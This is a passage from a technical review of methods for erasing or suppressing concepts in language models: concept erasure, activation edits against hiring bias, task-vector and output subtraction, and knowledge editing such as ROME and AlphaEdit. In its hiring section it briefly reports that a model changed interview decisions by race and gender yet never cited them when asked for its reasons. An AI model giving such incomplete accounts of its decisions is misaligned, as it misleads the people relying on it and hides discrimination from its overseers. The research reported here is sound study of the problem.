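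Results on tweets suggest that the effect of erasure also depends on how strongly the concept is correlated with the task. Saillenfest and Lemberger erased "race", which in this dataset means African-American or standard American English, from activations used to detect happy and sad tweets. Their version of the dataset was balanced, so mood and dialect were uncorrelated. An earlier nonlinear method, FaRM, lowered the recovery of dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy on mood fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. (LEOPARD did worse here, at 57.2% and 70.2%.) When Akbari and colleagues unbalanced such data, so that up to 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets in the other, erasure reduced accuracy on mood more. They attribute this to a biased estimate of the dependence, though some of the loss follows arithmetically from the correlation and would occur even with a perfect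 estimate.

### Hidden overall, visible among nurses

In a hypothetical group of 100 women and 100 men, 80 of the women are nurses and 20 are engineers, while the proportions are reversed for the men. A program predicts each person's job from activations that contain no information about gender, so it must predict "nurse" equally often for women and men, say for 50 of each. At best, it gets all 20 female engineers right but misclassifies 30 of the 80 female nurses as engineers. It also misclassifies 30 of the 80 male engineers as nurses. Its accuracy can't exceed 70%, even if every job could be predicted perfectly from the original activations.

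These forced mistakes also reveal a person's gender to anyone who knows their true job, even though the prediction alone reveals nothing about gender. For example, if the program predicts "engineer" for someone known to be a nurse, that person must be a woman, because the program made that mistake only with female nurses.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this conditional leakage, and they proved a general version in November 2026. Let W be the task label, such as the job, and Z the attribute to be erased. If W and Z are associated, no score can meet all three of these conditions:

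- it carries information about W
- it is independent of Z overall
- it is independent of Z among people with the same W.

A linear version of the theorem, which replaces independence with equal averages, applies to LEACE. So a stronger erasure method still has the problem if it aims for independence over the whole population. The problem can also arise when W and Z are not associated. In the table of four biographies, the style coordinate alone is independent of gender, so no probe could read gender from it, but anyone who also knows the job can use it to determine gender exactly.

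He and colleagues tested this on image models' activations for 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 39% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a tube, compared with 1% of the rest. The researchers scored each attack by the probability that it ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

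After LEACE, an attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, down from 0.870 before the erasure. Two common checks did not detect this remaining information. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to calculate the edit. A stronger attack on new images scored 0.804, but the diagnosis alone would have given 0.886, so the activations seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. The score of a linear detector for collapsed lungs also fell, from 0.907 to 0.731.

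The alternative makes the averages equal separately among patients with the condition and among those without it. This left the leak within each diagnosis almost unchanged, at 0.767, but restored the linear detector to 0.865. It deliberately keeps the overall association, which anyone allowed to know the diagnosis can infer anyway. On 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them only weakly associated, the benefit was small and not statistically significant. Neither version stopped nonlinear attacks. The theorem applies to text as much as to images, but the size of the leak could be quite different in a language model.

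### Race and gender in simulated hiring

All these results concern what a probe can recover. The strongest evidence that subtraction can also change a language model's decisions comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview job candidates, using 111 real résumés from information technology. They changed only the names and pronouns on each résumé to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates between these groups.

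Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and the figures are averages across all four. In a simple setting the instructions seemed to work, since the four open models showed racial gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps grew to as much as 12 points, and always favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but when asked for reasons, it never mentioned race or gender.

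To calculate the directions, they used a separate set of short, artificial scenarios. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for one group from the average for the other, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender. While the model read a résumé, they changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u_race − b_race) u_race − (v·u_gender − b_gender) u_gender.

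The number b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, so the edit moves every candidate to a neutral position between the groups instead of to zero. It does this for every token at every layer. Setting the projection to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, worked for Gemma 2 and Mistral in early trials but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

With the edit, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks also tested a clue that they had not used to build the directions, replacing the names with membership of an alumni network. Without the edit, models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this gap too, so it evidently acted on something broader than the names.

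No run used subtraction by itself, so the comparison is between an instruction alone and an instruction plus subtraction. But adding subtraction succeeded where four different instructions had failed.

### How far the hiring result reaches

The models lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, scores fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B.

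The edit's effect on how many candidates the models accept is harder to interpret. In the simple setting, average acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma 3 12B's rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, and Mistral Small's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't easily explain Gemma's rise of 13.5 points. If every group had moved to the average rate, the average would have stayed about the same. Even if every group had moved up to the rate of the most favoured one, race and gender gaps of 12 points each would have raised the average by only about 12. The edit probably also changed how strict the model was, which matters to an employer even when it affects all groups equally.

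The experiment covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts generally had no detailed job description. It also doesn't show that the association is gone. Karvonen and Marks say their method neutralises the influence of race and gender on decisions without necessarily erasing the model's concepts of either, and that the model may still link "nurse" with caregiving. Because the weights are unchanged, the method only suppresses the association, though more robustly than an instruction in the prompt does.

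An earlier experiment was less encouraging about whether a direction found in one setting works in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) had two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, decide on invented applicants to universities and jobs. Gemma favoured White and Asian applicants over Black and Latino ones, unlike the larger models that Karvonen and Marks tested. Some instructions against discrimination made Gemma's bias worse, and others led it to reject everyone.

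Researchers looked for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together encode race. They transplanted part of the model's activation for one applicant into its activation for another, and adjusted the subspace until the transplant changed the decision in the same way as changing the name would. For Gemma, the best subspace had 500 of 2,048 dimensions, and transplants matched the effect of a new name up to 85% of the time.

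Nguyen and Tan measured bias by how much a model's decisions varied across races for the same qualifications, on a scale from 0 to 50. Replacing each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races lowered Gemma's bias from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring. Deleting the subspace lowered it to 2.60 in admissions and 0 in hiring, but the hiring score was 0 only because Gemma then rejected every applicant, so a bias score means little without the acceptance rate.

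They then took a subspace from admissions and tried it elsewhere:

- On hiring decisions it worked well, lowering the bias from 7.28 to 2.67.
- When the same admissions profile appeared as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging cut the acceptance rate by 37 points, so that Gemma accepted almost nobody.
- When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the bias fell from 22.32 to 4.83. But averaging the entire activation, and not just the race subspace, brought it down to 5.05, so the subspace deserves little of the credit.

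Results for Llama were weaker still. Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and calculated their directions from artificial scenarios partly to test whether the directions would work on real résumés. They did, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say why this one succeeded. Karvonen and Marks used larger models, one direction per concept instead of hundreds, and edits at every layer and token instead of at the last token of one layer. Until someone varies these choices one at a time, success with one set of prompts is weak evidence that the method will work with another.

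### Can later layers put the concept back?

An edit at a single layer is likely to fall short, because later layers could restore what it removed. One way this could happen is through attention, the step at each layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. If an edit removes information about an applicant's race only from the last token, the next layer can pick it up again from the applicant's name.

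Editing every token closes that route, but a later layer can still make the concept linearly readable, because layers are nonlinear. In the table of four biographies, no linear probe can learn gender from the activations. But if the next layer multiplies job by style, its output contains a coordinate that is 1 for women and −1 for men, which a linear probe can read.

Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE to each layer of the model in turn. They argue that this may be enough in practice, since networks seem to encode many features linearly. The hiring results give that view some support, because Karvonen and Marks also edited every layer and brought the gaps close to zero with purely linear edits.

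The argument for compensation is stronger than the direct evidence for it. The bias that remained after Nguyen and Tan's edit could mean that Gemma's later layers derived race from the name again, but it could also mean that the edited subspace captured race imperfectly. Karvonen and Marks did not compare editing one layer with editing all of them. A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter by erasing the concept at one layer, then training a new probe at each later layer to see whether its accuracy rises.

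## Subtracting the difference between two models

To edit activations, a researcher first has to find the directions that encode a concept. A researcher can skip this step by training a second model to show more of the unwanted association and subtracting the difference between the two models. Subtracting the difference in weights changes the model permanently, while subtracting the difference in outputs changes only the probabilities of the next word. Both methods mainly require text with the unwanted quality, such as abusive comments, stereotyped sentences or, in principle, articles from a censored press.

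### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the version that works on weights. They fine-tune a model on the unwanted text and call the change in its weights a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original.

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights. Adding τ to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model. To weaken the behaviour, they move the weights the opposite way:

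θ_new = θ_original − λτ.

The number λ sets the size of the step. If fine-tuning on abusive text raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, subtraction with λ = 1 lowers the original weight to 0.47. Since the fine-tuning step makes the model more abusive, the opposite step may make it less abusive. Language models aren't linear, so only an experiment can show whether this works.

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large. They fine-tuned the model on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 out of 1, then subtracted the task vector. Each version of the model generated 1,000 texts that began "I don't care if this is controversial", and a classifier scored them for toxicity. To check for damage, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 16 means the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower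 is better. They used the largest λ, up to 1, that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's.

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |
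| Random change of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the toxic comments less probable. It removed toxic outputs by wrecking the model. The random change had no effect, so the direction of τ matters, not just its size. Subtraction also beat fine-tuning on non-toxic comments on all three measures.

The results were weaker for smaller models. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. On prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic replies, a good deal of toxicity remained even in GPT-2 Large.

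In experiments on image models, Ilharco and colleagues also found that subtraction worked best where fine-tuning had improved performance most. If a model already shows a behaviour strongly, further training on it changes little, so τ is a poor guide to reducing it. GPT-2 Large suited the method because it seldom wrote abuse before fine-tuning. Subtraction might work less well on a model trained mainly on censored newspapers, which would already have most of their slant.

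### Worse than guessing

One image result looks like complete forgetting. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with labels, identified 76.4% of handwritten digits before Ilharco and colleagues subtracted a task vector for digits, and 2.7% afterward. Its accuracy on a broad set of photographs fell only from 75.5% to 74.9%.

But 2.7% is too low for a model that has lost the information. The ten digits are about equally common, so a model that knew nothing about them would be right roughly 10% of the time, even if it gave the same answer to every image. To do much worse than that, the model must still be distinguishing the digits and systematically giving wrong answers, like the model that reliably answers "1949" when the correct year is 1948. At least in this case, subtraction reversed the association instead of removing it.

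The same calculation doesn't work for the toxicity results, because toxic text has no chance level. A retraining test or a probe might show whether the toxicity is still there, but Ilharco and colleagues used neither. Anyone who has the task vector can also undo the edit by adding λτ back, which restores the original weights exactly.

### From abuse to stereotypes

*Bias Vector* (Shirafuji, Takenaka and Taguchi, 2024) and *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) both applied task vectors to social bias. Dige and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and three of Meta's older OPT models on 14,872 examples. About 4,200 were stereotypes about race, profession, gender or religion, and the rest were online comments that attacked people's identity or were sexually explicit.

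They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. The score is the share of pairs for which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so the target is 50%. With λ = 0.6, Llama-2's score fell from 66.7% to 58.8%, nearly half the way to the target. Its accuracy barely changed on trivia questions, from 62.0% to 61.8%, and fell from 59.2% to 57.1% on commonsense questions. With λ = 1, the bias score fell further, but commonsense accuracy dropped to 52.4% and trivia accuracy to 57.3%.

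A model can score 50% and still have stereotypes. It would get that score if it strongly favoured the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly opposed it in the other half.

Dige and colleagues also reported a separate score for each kind of bias. This is a useful check because an edit aimed at one bias can make others worse, as *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) warns. Most of the results were good. For example, Llama-2's nationality score fell from 59.7% to 50.0%, although nationality was not a category in the fine-tuning data. In OPT-2.7B, however, the disability score rose from 72.3% to 75.4%.

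Sample outputs show both the benefit and the drawback of the edit. The original Llama-2 continued "Socialism is a political, social, and" with "100% evil ideology", while the edited model gave a neutral definition. But when the prompt was about the beliefs of Christian Identity, the original described a violent, racist and anti-Semitic movement, and the edited model wrote about Ford pickup trucks. At λ = 1, a prompt about where Sikhs live produced a notice about the 1911 census of England and Wales. These single examples don't show how often such failures happen. Still, a model that produces unrelated text when prompted about racism could score well on a test of bias while being of little use to someone studying racism.

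Like Ilharco and colleagues, Dige and colleagues judged the edited models by their predictions and generated text. They ran no retraining tests or probes, so the stereotypes may still be in the weights.

### What toxic comments share with physics books

Fine-tuning a model on toxic comments also gives it practice in English grammar, the style of online comments and the topics people argue about. All of this goes into τ, so subtracting τ can remove ordinary abilities along with toxicity. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why plain task vectors did poorly on Llama-2-7B. They measured toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, the latter of which includes a lot of implicit hostility towards minorities. They also gave the model four tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

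| Version of Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Average on ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

On ToxiGen, subtracting the whole vector did more harm than good. On RealToxicityPrompts, it cut toxicity by two thirds, but with the same kind of loss in ability.

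To find which part of the toxic task vector reflects ordinary ability, Damirchi and colleagues compared it with the task vectors of seven other versions of the same model, fine-tuned on text such as physics books, novels about Rome and sets of instructions. Any weight changes the toxic model shares with these versions probably have little to do with toxicity.

At each layer, a task vector is a matrix W whose columns span the directions in which fine-tuning can change that layer's output. The projection P, calculated from W, is a matrix that keeps the part of any vector that lies along those directions and discards the rest. Let P₁ be the projection for the toxic model and P₂ the projection for the physics model. Both projections leave a direction unchanged if both models use it, so the product P₁P₂ multiplies that direction by 1. The product multiplies a direction by 0 if only one model uses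 it and it is at right angles to every direction the other uses.

For a simple case, suppose that a layer has three directions, for fluency, hostility and physics. The toxic model changes the first two, and the physics model changes the first and third. Then

P₁ = diag(1, 1, 0), P₂ = diag(1, 0, 1), P₁P₂ = diag(1, 0, 0),

where diag lists the factor by which each direction is multiplied. Only fluency survives, so it is the shared component. Removing it from the toxic task vector leaves hostility, which is the part to subtract.

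In a real model the directions rarely match exactly, so the factors (the eigenvalues of P₁P₂) fall between 0 and 1. Each is the squared cosine of an angle between the two sets of directions. Damirchi and colleagues treat a direction as shared if the factor is above 0.85, which corresponds to an angle of less than about 23 degrees. They then split the toxic task vector in two:

W_shared = P_shared W and W_unique = W − W_shared.

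They repeat this with the other fine-tuned models and subtract a multiple of what is left. This works only if fine-tuning changes each layer along relatively few directions. If the physics model had changed each layer along every direction, P₂ would leave every vector unchanged, and the whole toxic task vector would count as shared.

Two further experiments support their explanation. As they subtracted more, ability fell fastest when they used only two other models to find the shared component, and least when they used all seven. Ability also fell sharply when they set the threshold so high that shared directions counted as unique.

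What counts as shared depends on which other models are compared. If all of them had absorbed a stereotype, the method would treat it as ordinary ability and preserve it. That is unlikely for open abuse, but quite possible for the link between "nurse" and "she", which appears in many kinds of text, or for a slant common to all the newspapers in a censored country. Damirchi and colleagues also tried the method on image classifiers and an image generator, but in language models they tested it only on toxicity. In those tests they too relied on the model's outputs and test scores, and did not run a retraining test.

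### Subtracting at the output

The output version came first. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) left the original model alone and fine-tuned two others, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. All three models read the same text, and the program combines their probabilities for the next token:

log p_new = log p_base + α(log p_clean − log p_biased),

after which it rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A token becomes more likely if the clean model gives it a higher probability than the biased model does, and less likely if the reverse is true. The number α sets the strength. Because both fine-tuned models learned from the same kind of online comments, anything the comments have in common, such as their informal style, should largely cancel out. This does part of the job that Damirchi and colleagues do with projections.

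Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large with α = 2 and generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. At least one continuation was toxic for 52.0% of prompts with the original model, 46.4% with the clean model alone, and 12.8% with the subtraction, so most of the benefit came from the difference between the clean and toxic models. Human raters found the resulting text less toxic than GPT-2's own and about as fluent.

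The two extra models can be small. When they were based on GPT-2 Small, toxicity was 11.8%. The same approach reduced toxicity from 51.5% to 11.1% in a version of GPT-3. Liu and colleagues couldn't access that model's weights, so they used only the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned for the top 100 tokens. About 650 toxic comments and a similar amount of non-toxic text were enough to reduce toxicity substantially, though more data worked better.

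Doing without the clean model was less successful. If the base model takes its place, the formula becomes

log p_new = (1 + α) log p_base − α log p_biased.

This lowered toxicity to 19.1%, but the text was less fluent and more repetitive. It did far worse at turning negative prompts into positive text, evidently because steering the model away from negative text was not enough to steer it toward positive text. Only 4.4% of continuations were positive, compared with 36.4% when a model trained on positive film reviews was included.

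This second formula is also roughly what subtracting a task vector does. If small changes in the weights change the model's scores z in proportion, then

z(θ − λτ) ≈ z(θ) − λ[z(θ + τ) − z(θ)] = (1 + λ) z_base − λ z_biased.

Ilharco and colleagues found good support for a related approximation when they added task vectors in image models. The combined model's accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy from averaging the separate models' outputs. They did not test subtraction, where the approximation may be worse because the new weights lie outside the range between the two models' weights.

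Subtracting outputs also did little on ToxiGen. In the comparison by Damirchi and colleagues, an output method called contrastive decoding left Llama-2's ability almost intact, at 35.6, but lowered its ToxiGen score only from 79.1 to 73.5. They took these figures from earlier work, so the settings may not match their own. Damage to ordinary ability therefore can't be the only reason simple subtraction works poorly on this benchmark. Perhaps implicit hostility depends less on individual word choices.

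Like an output filter, this method leaves the original weights unchanged, so the association remains intact in them. Liu and colleagues ran no retraining tests or probes, but neither could have shown that the association had been removed.

### How much to subtract from "she"

Subtracting too much is a minor problem with toxicity, since few people mind if a model is more polite than necessary. With a stereotype, it creates the opposite stereotype. Suppose that three models continue "The nurse said that" as follows, and ignore all words other than "she" and "he":

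| Model | "she" | "he" | Odds of "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Biased | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Clean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding and subtracting logarithms is the same as multiplying and dividing odds, so the formula gives

new odds = 4 × (1/9)^α.

With α = 1, the odds are 4/9. "She" now has a probability of about 0.31 and "he" about 0.69, so the model favours men instead of women. This happens because the formula subtracts the whole difference between the biased and clean models, but the base model was less biased than the biased one. The probabilities are equal when 9^α = 4, so α = ln 4 / ln 9, or about 0.63. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used for toxicity, the probability of "she" would fall to about 0.05.

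An α that balances one occupation usually won't balance another. If the base model gives "she" 0.6 after "The teacher said that", and the other two models give the same probabilities as before, then α = 0.63 lowers "she" to 0.27 instead of 0.5. One α can balance every occupation only if the base model's bias, in log odds, is always the same fraction of the difference between the biased and clean models. Subtraction in weight space has a similar problem because it uses one λ for the whole model.

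The method can also fail to remove a strong association. To avoid producing nonsense, Liu and colleagues first keep only the base model's most probable tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities total at least 90%. At 0.8 and 0.2, both pronouns survive this step. If the base model gave "she" 0.95, however, "she" alone would reach the threshold, so "he" would be discarded before the subtraction and no value of α could restore it.

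### Letting the strength vary

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use a version of output subtraction that sets its own strength for each token. They call it soft contrastive decoding, and they use it to rewrite toxic training text. A base model receives a toxic passage and an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity. A small model fine-tuned on hate speech reads the same input. At each step, the program measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are and converts this into a number α between 0 and 1. It then finds the tokens that the toxic model rates higher than the base model does, picks those with the largest gaps, and lowers their scores:

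z_new = z_base − α |z_toxic|.

All other tokens keep their scores. When the models nearly agree, α is small, so the program changes fewer scores and changes them less. This avoids having to choose one α for every context, but there is no clean model for judging where to stop subtracting. The size of the penalty is also somewhat arbitrary, because adding the same amount to all of the toxic model's scores would change the penalty without changing that model's probabilities.

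The program writes several versions of each passage and keeps the one that best combines low toxicity with closeness to the original meaning. Shao and colleagues then fine-tuned other models on the rewritten text and gave them ToxiGen prompts. For GPT2-XL, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 54% to 18%. It fell from 40% to 19% for hostility towards disabled people, a category they had left out of the hate speech used for training and rewriting. Llama-2-7B improved by similar amounts.

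In a simplified version of the experiment, rewriting with the instruction alone reduced GPT2-XL's figure only to 48%, while adding the subtraction reduced it to 26%. Most of the reduction therefore came from the subtraction when a model with 3 billion weights did the rewriting. With a 7-billion-weight model, the subtraction made almost no difference, perhaps because the larger model could follow the instruction well enough on its own. The fine-tuned models' text also became more uniform. The proportion of distinct three-word sequences in GPT2-XL's output fell from 0.46 to 0.22.

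Shao and colleagues argue that cleaning the data keeps a model from learning toxicity. Their experiment doesn't test this, because GPT2-XL and the other models were trained on ordinary web text before being fine-tuned on the rewritten passages. Fine-tuning may only have suppressed toxicity they had already learned, and Shao and colleagues didn't retrain the models on toxic text to check. A proper test would train one model from scratch on the original text and another on the rewritten text, then compare how quickly each learns to write abuse.

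## Rewriting single facts in the weights

Knowledge editing is far narrower than subtracting a task vector, which can change every weight in a model to weaken one general behaviour. It changes a small part of the weights to replace one stored fact with another, and aims to leave the rest of the model alone. If a model stores each fact in a place that researchers can find, they could perhaps find and overwrite an unwanted association in the same way. The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022).

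### Where the model looks up the Space Needle

Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". To find out where GPT-2 XL recalls this fact, they ran the model three times on "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they left the input unchanged and recorded every activation. In the second, they added random noise to the word vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single activation to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation must carry information the model needs to recall the fact.

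Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Each layer contains attention and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. At the subject's last token, restoring a feed-forward network's output recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention's output recovered only 1.6.

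Meng and colleagues concluded that when a model reaches the end of a subject's name, feed-forward networks in its middle layers retrieve what it has learned about that subject. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

### Changing one entry in the store

A feed-forward network contains two matrices. Meng and colleagues treat the second, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that reaches W when the model reads the subject's name, and the value Wk is what W returns, which encodes facts about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME makes W return a new value for that one key:

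1. It computes the key by averaging over 50 short random openings, each followed by "Space Needle", so that the key doesn't depend on one context.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the network's output. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. It inserts the pair into the matrix:

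W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Here C describes how keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by k cancels the fraction and leaves W_new k = v, as intended. W_new is the matrix that maps k to v while changing the values of the other keys the least.

The change is called rank-one because it is the product of one column and one row. It follows that the edit can shift the value of any other key q in only one direction:

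W_new q = Wq + s(v − Wk), where s = kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k.

To simplify, suppose that C is the identity matrix and that all keys have length 1. Then s is the cosine similarity between the two keys. A subject whose key is at right angles to the Space Needle's keeps its old value exactly. If the key for another Seattle landmark has a similarity of 0.3 to the Space Needle's, that landmark's value shifts in the same direction by 30% of the change made for the Space Needle.

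The update also leaves a regular pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer, and how to identify the edited relation from the altered matrix.

### Efficacy, generalisation and locality

Researchers usually judge an edit by three scores:

- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, using the wording of the edit.
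- Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases.
- Locality, also called specificity, uses questions about similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct. It is the share for which the model still prefers that answer to the new one.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure these, with 21,919 false facts that a model initially considers unlikely. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for generalisation and 75.4% for locality, down from 78.1% locality before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% efficacy, but locality fell to 40.4%, so the model often gave the new answer for the wrong subjects too.

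One ROME edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The edited model generalised from the new fact by making up others, writing that Curie had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. ROME also edits facts in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

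All three scores compare only the probabilities of two answers, so a model that chose between them at random would score about 50% on each. None of them measures whether the weights still contain the old fact.

### From one edit to thousands

Correcting one fact is rarely enough. A stereotype about occupations involves many jobs, and the slant of a censored press would affect far more facts. ROME edits one fact at a time, while its successor MEMIT edits many at once, spreading the changes over several layers.

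Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, describe MEMIT's calculation as a compromise. Let K₁ and V₁ contain the keys and new values for the facts to change, and K₀ and V₀ the keys and existing values for the facts to keep. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises the total error on both:

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The solution is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁ is the difference between the new values and the current ones. Nobody can list everything a model has learned, so K₀ is built from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia facts.

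AlphaEdit, the method Fang and colleagues propose, tries to avoid the compromise. It multiplies the change by a projection P for which PK₀ = 0, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ = V₀.

The values of the sampled facts stay the same however large Δ is. AlphaEdit can therefore drop the second error term and fit only the new facts, with an extra penalty for disturbing earlier edits. In practice the protection is only approximate, because the sampled facts leave few directions completely unused, so Fang and colleagues also treat directions that are barely used as unused.

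They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, one batch after another:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.3% | 67.8% | 46.6% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the others, but locality still fell by more than 21 points. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same three scores, then continued editing. After 5,000 edits, Llama-3-8B scored 49.0%, 49.7% and 49.5%, no better than choosing at random. Two of the four models they tested had partly or almost fully recovered by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if damage only accumulates. Suresh and Hariharan could not rule out a fault in the evaluation. Llama-3-8B also lost general ability, with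 its score on the MMLU exam dropping from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because their layers are built differently. It worked well on Qwen2.5-3B. Even where the three scores were excellent, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or the published code caused this.

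### When the old answer comes back

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe a failure that the usual scores miss. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text comes first. For example, they edited a model to complete "The President of the United States is" with "Donald Trump" instead of "Joe Biden". The edit seemed to work, but when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the same words, the model answered "Joe Biden" again.

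They tried three kinds of opening text: a short Wikipedia passage about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer. The locality scores are for the cases with a Wikipedia passage. (MEND uses a separate network to predict the weight changes, r-ROME is a revised ROME, and PMET is another method that locates and edits facts.)

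| Method | Locality | Old answer after Wikipedia passage | After repetition | After question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 47.63% | 35.16% | 34.47% | 33.73% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.37% | 49.45% | 30.68% | 29.07% |
| ROME | 85.08% | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| MEMIT | 86.10% | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| r-ROME | 86.78% | 54.95% | 64.39% | 40.48% |
| AlphaEdit | 88.98% | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |
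| PMET | 90.00% | 70.33% | 66.67% | 39.29% |

AlphaEdit had an efficacy of 100% on these edits, yet the old answer returned in 72.53% of cases after a Wikipedia passage. This was the highest rate across all methods and openings, and the lowest was 29.07%. In this model, methods that disturbed neighbouring facts less tended to have higher rates of return after such a passage. This could be because more confined edits leave more of the old fact in place, but Qwen2.5-7B did not show the same pattern.

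Xie and colleagues tested only facts that the original model knew and for which the old answer had already returned after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or MEND. These percentages are therefore not the failure rates of ordinary edits. But the selection can't explain AlphaEdit's poor result relative to those three, because AlphaEdit's failures weren't used to select the cases.

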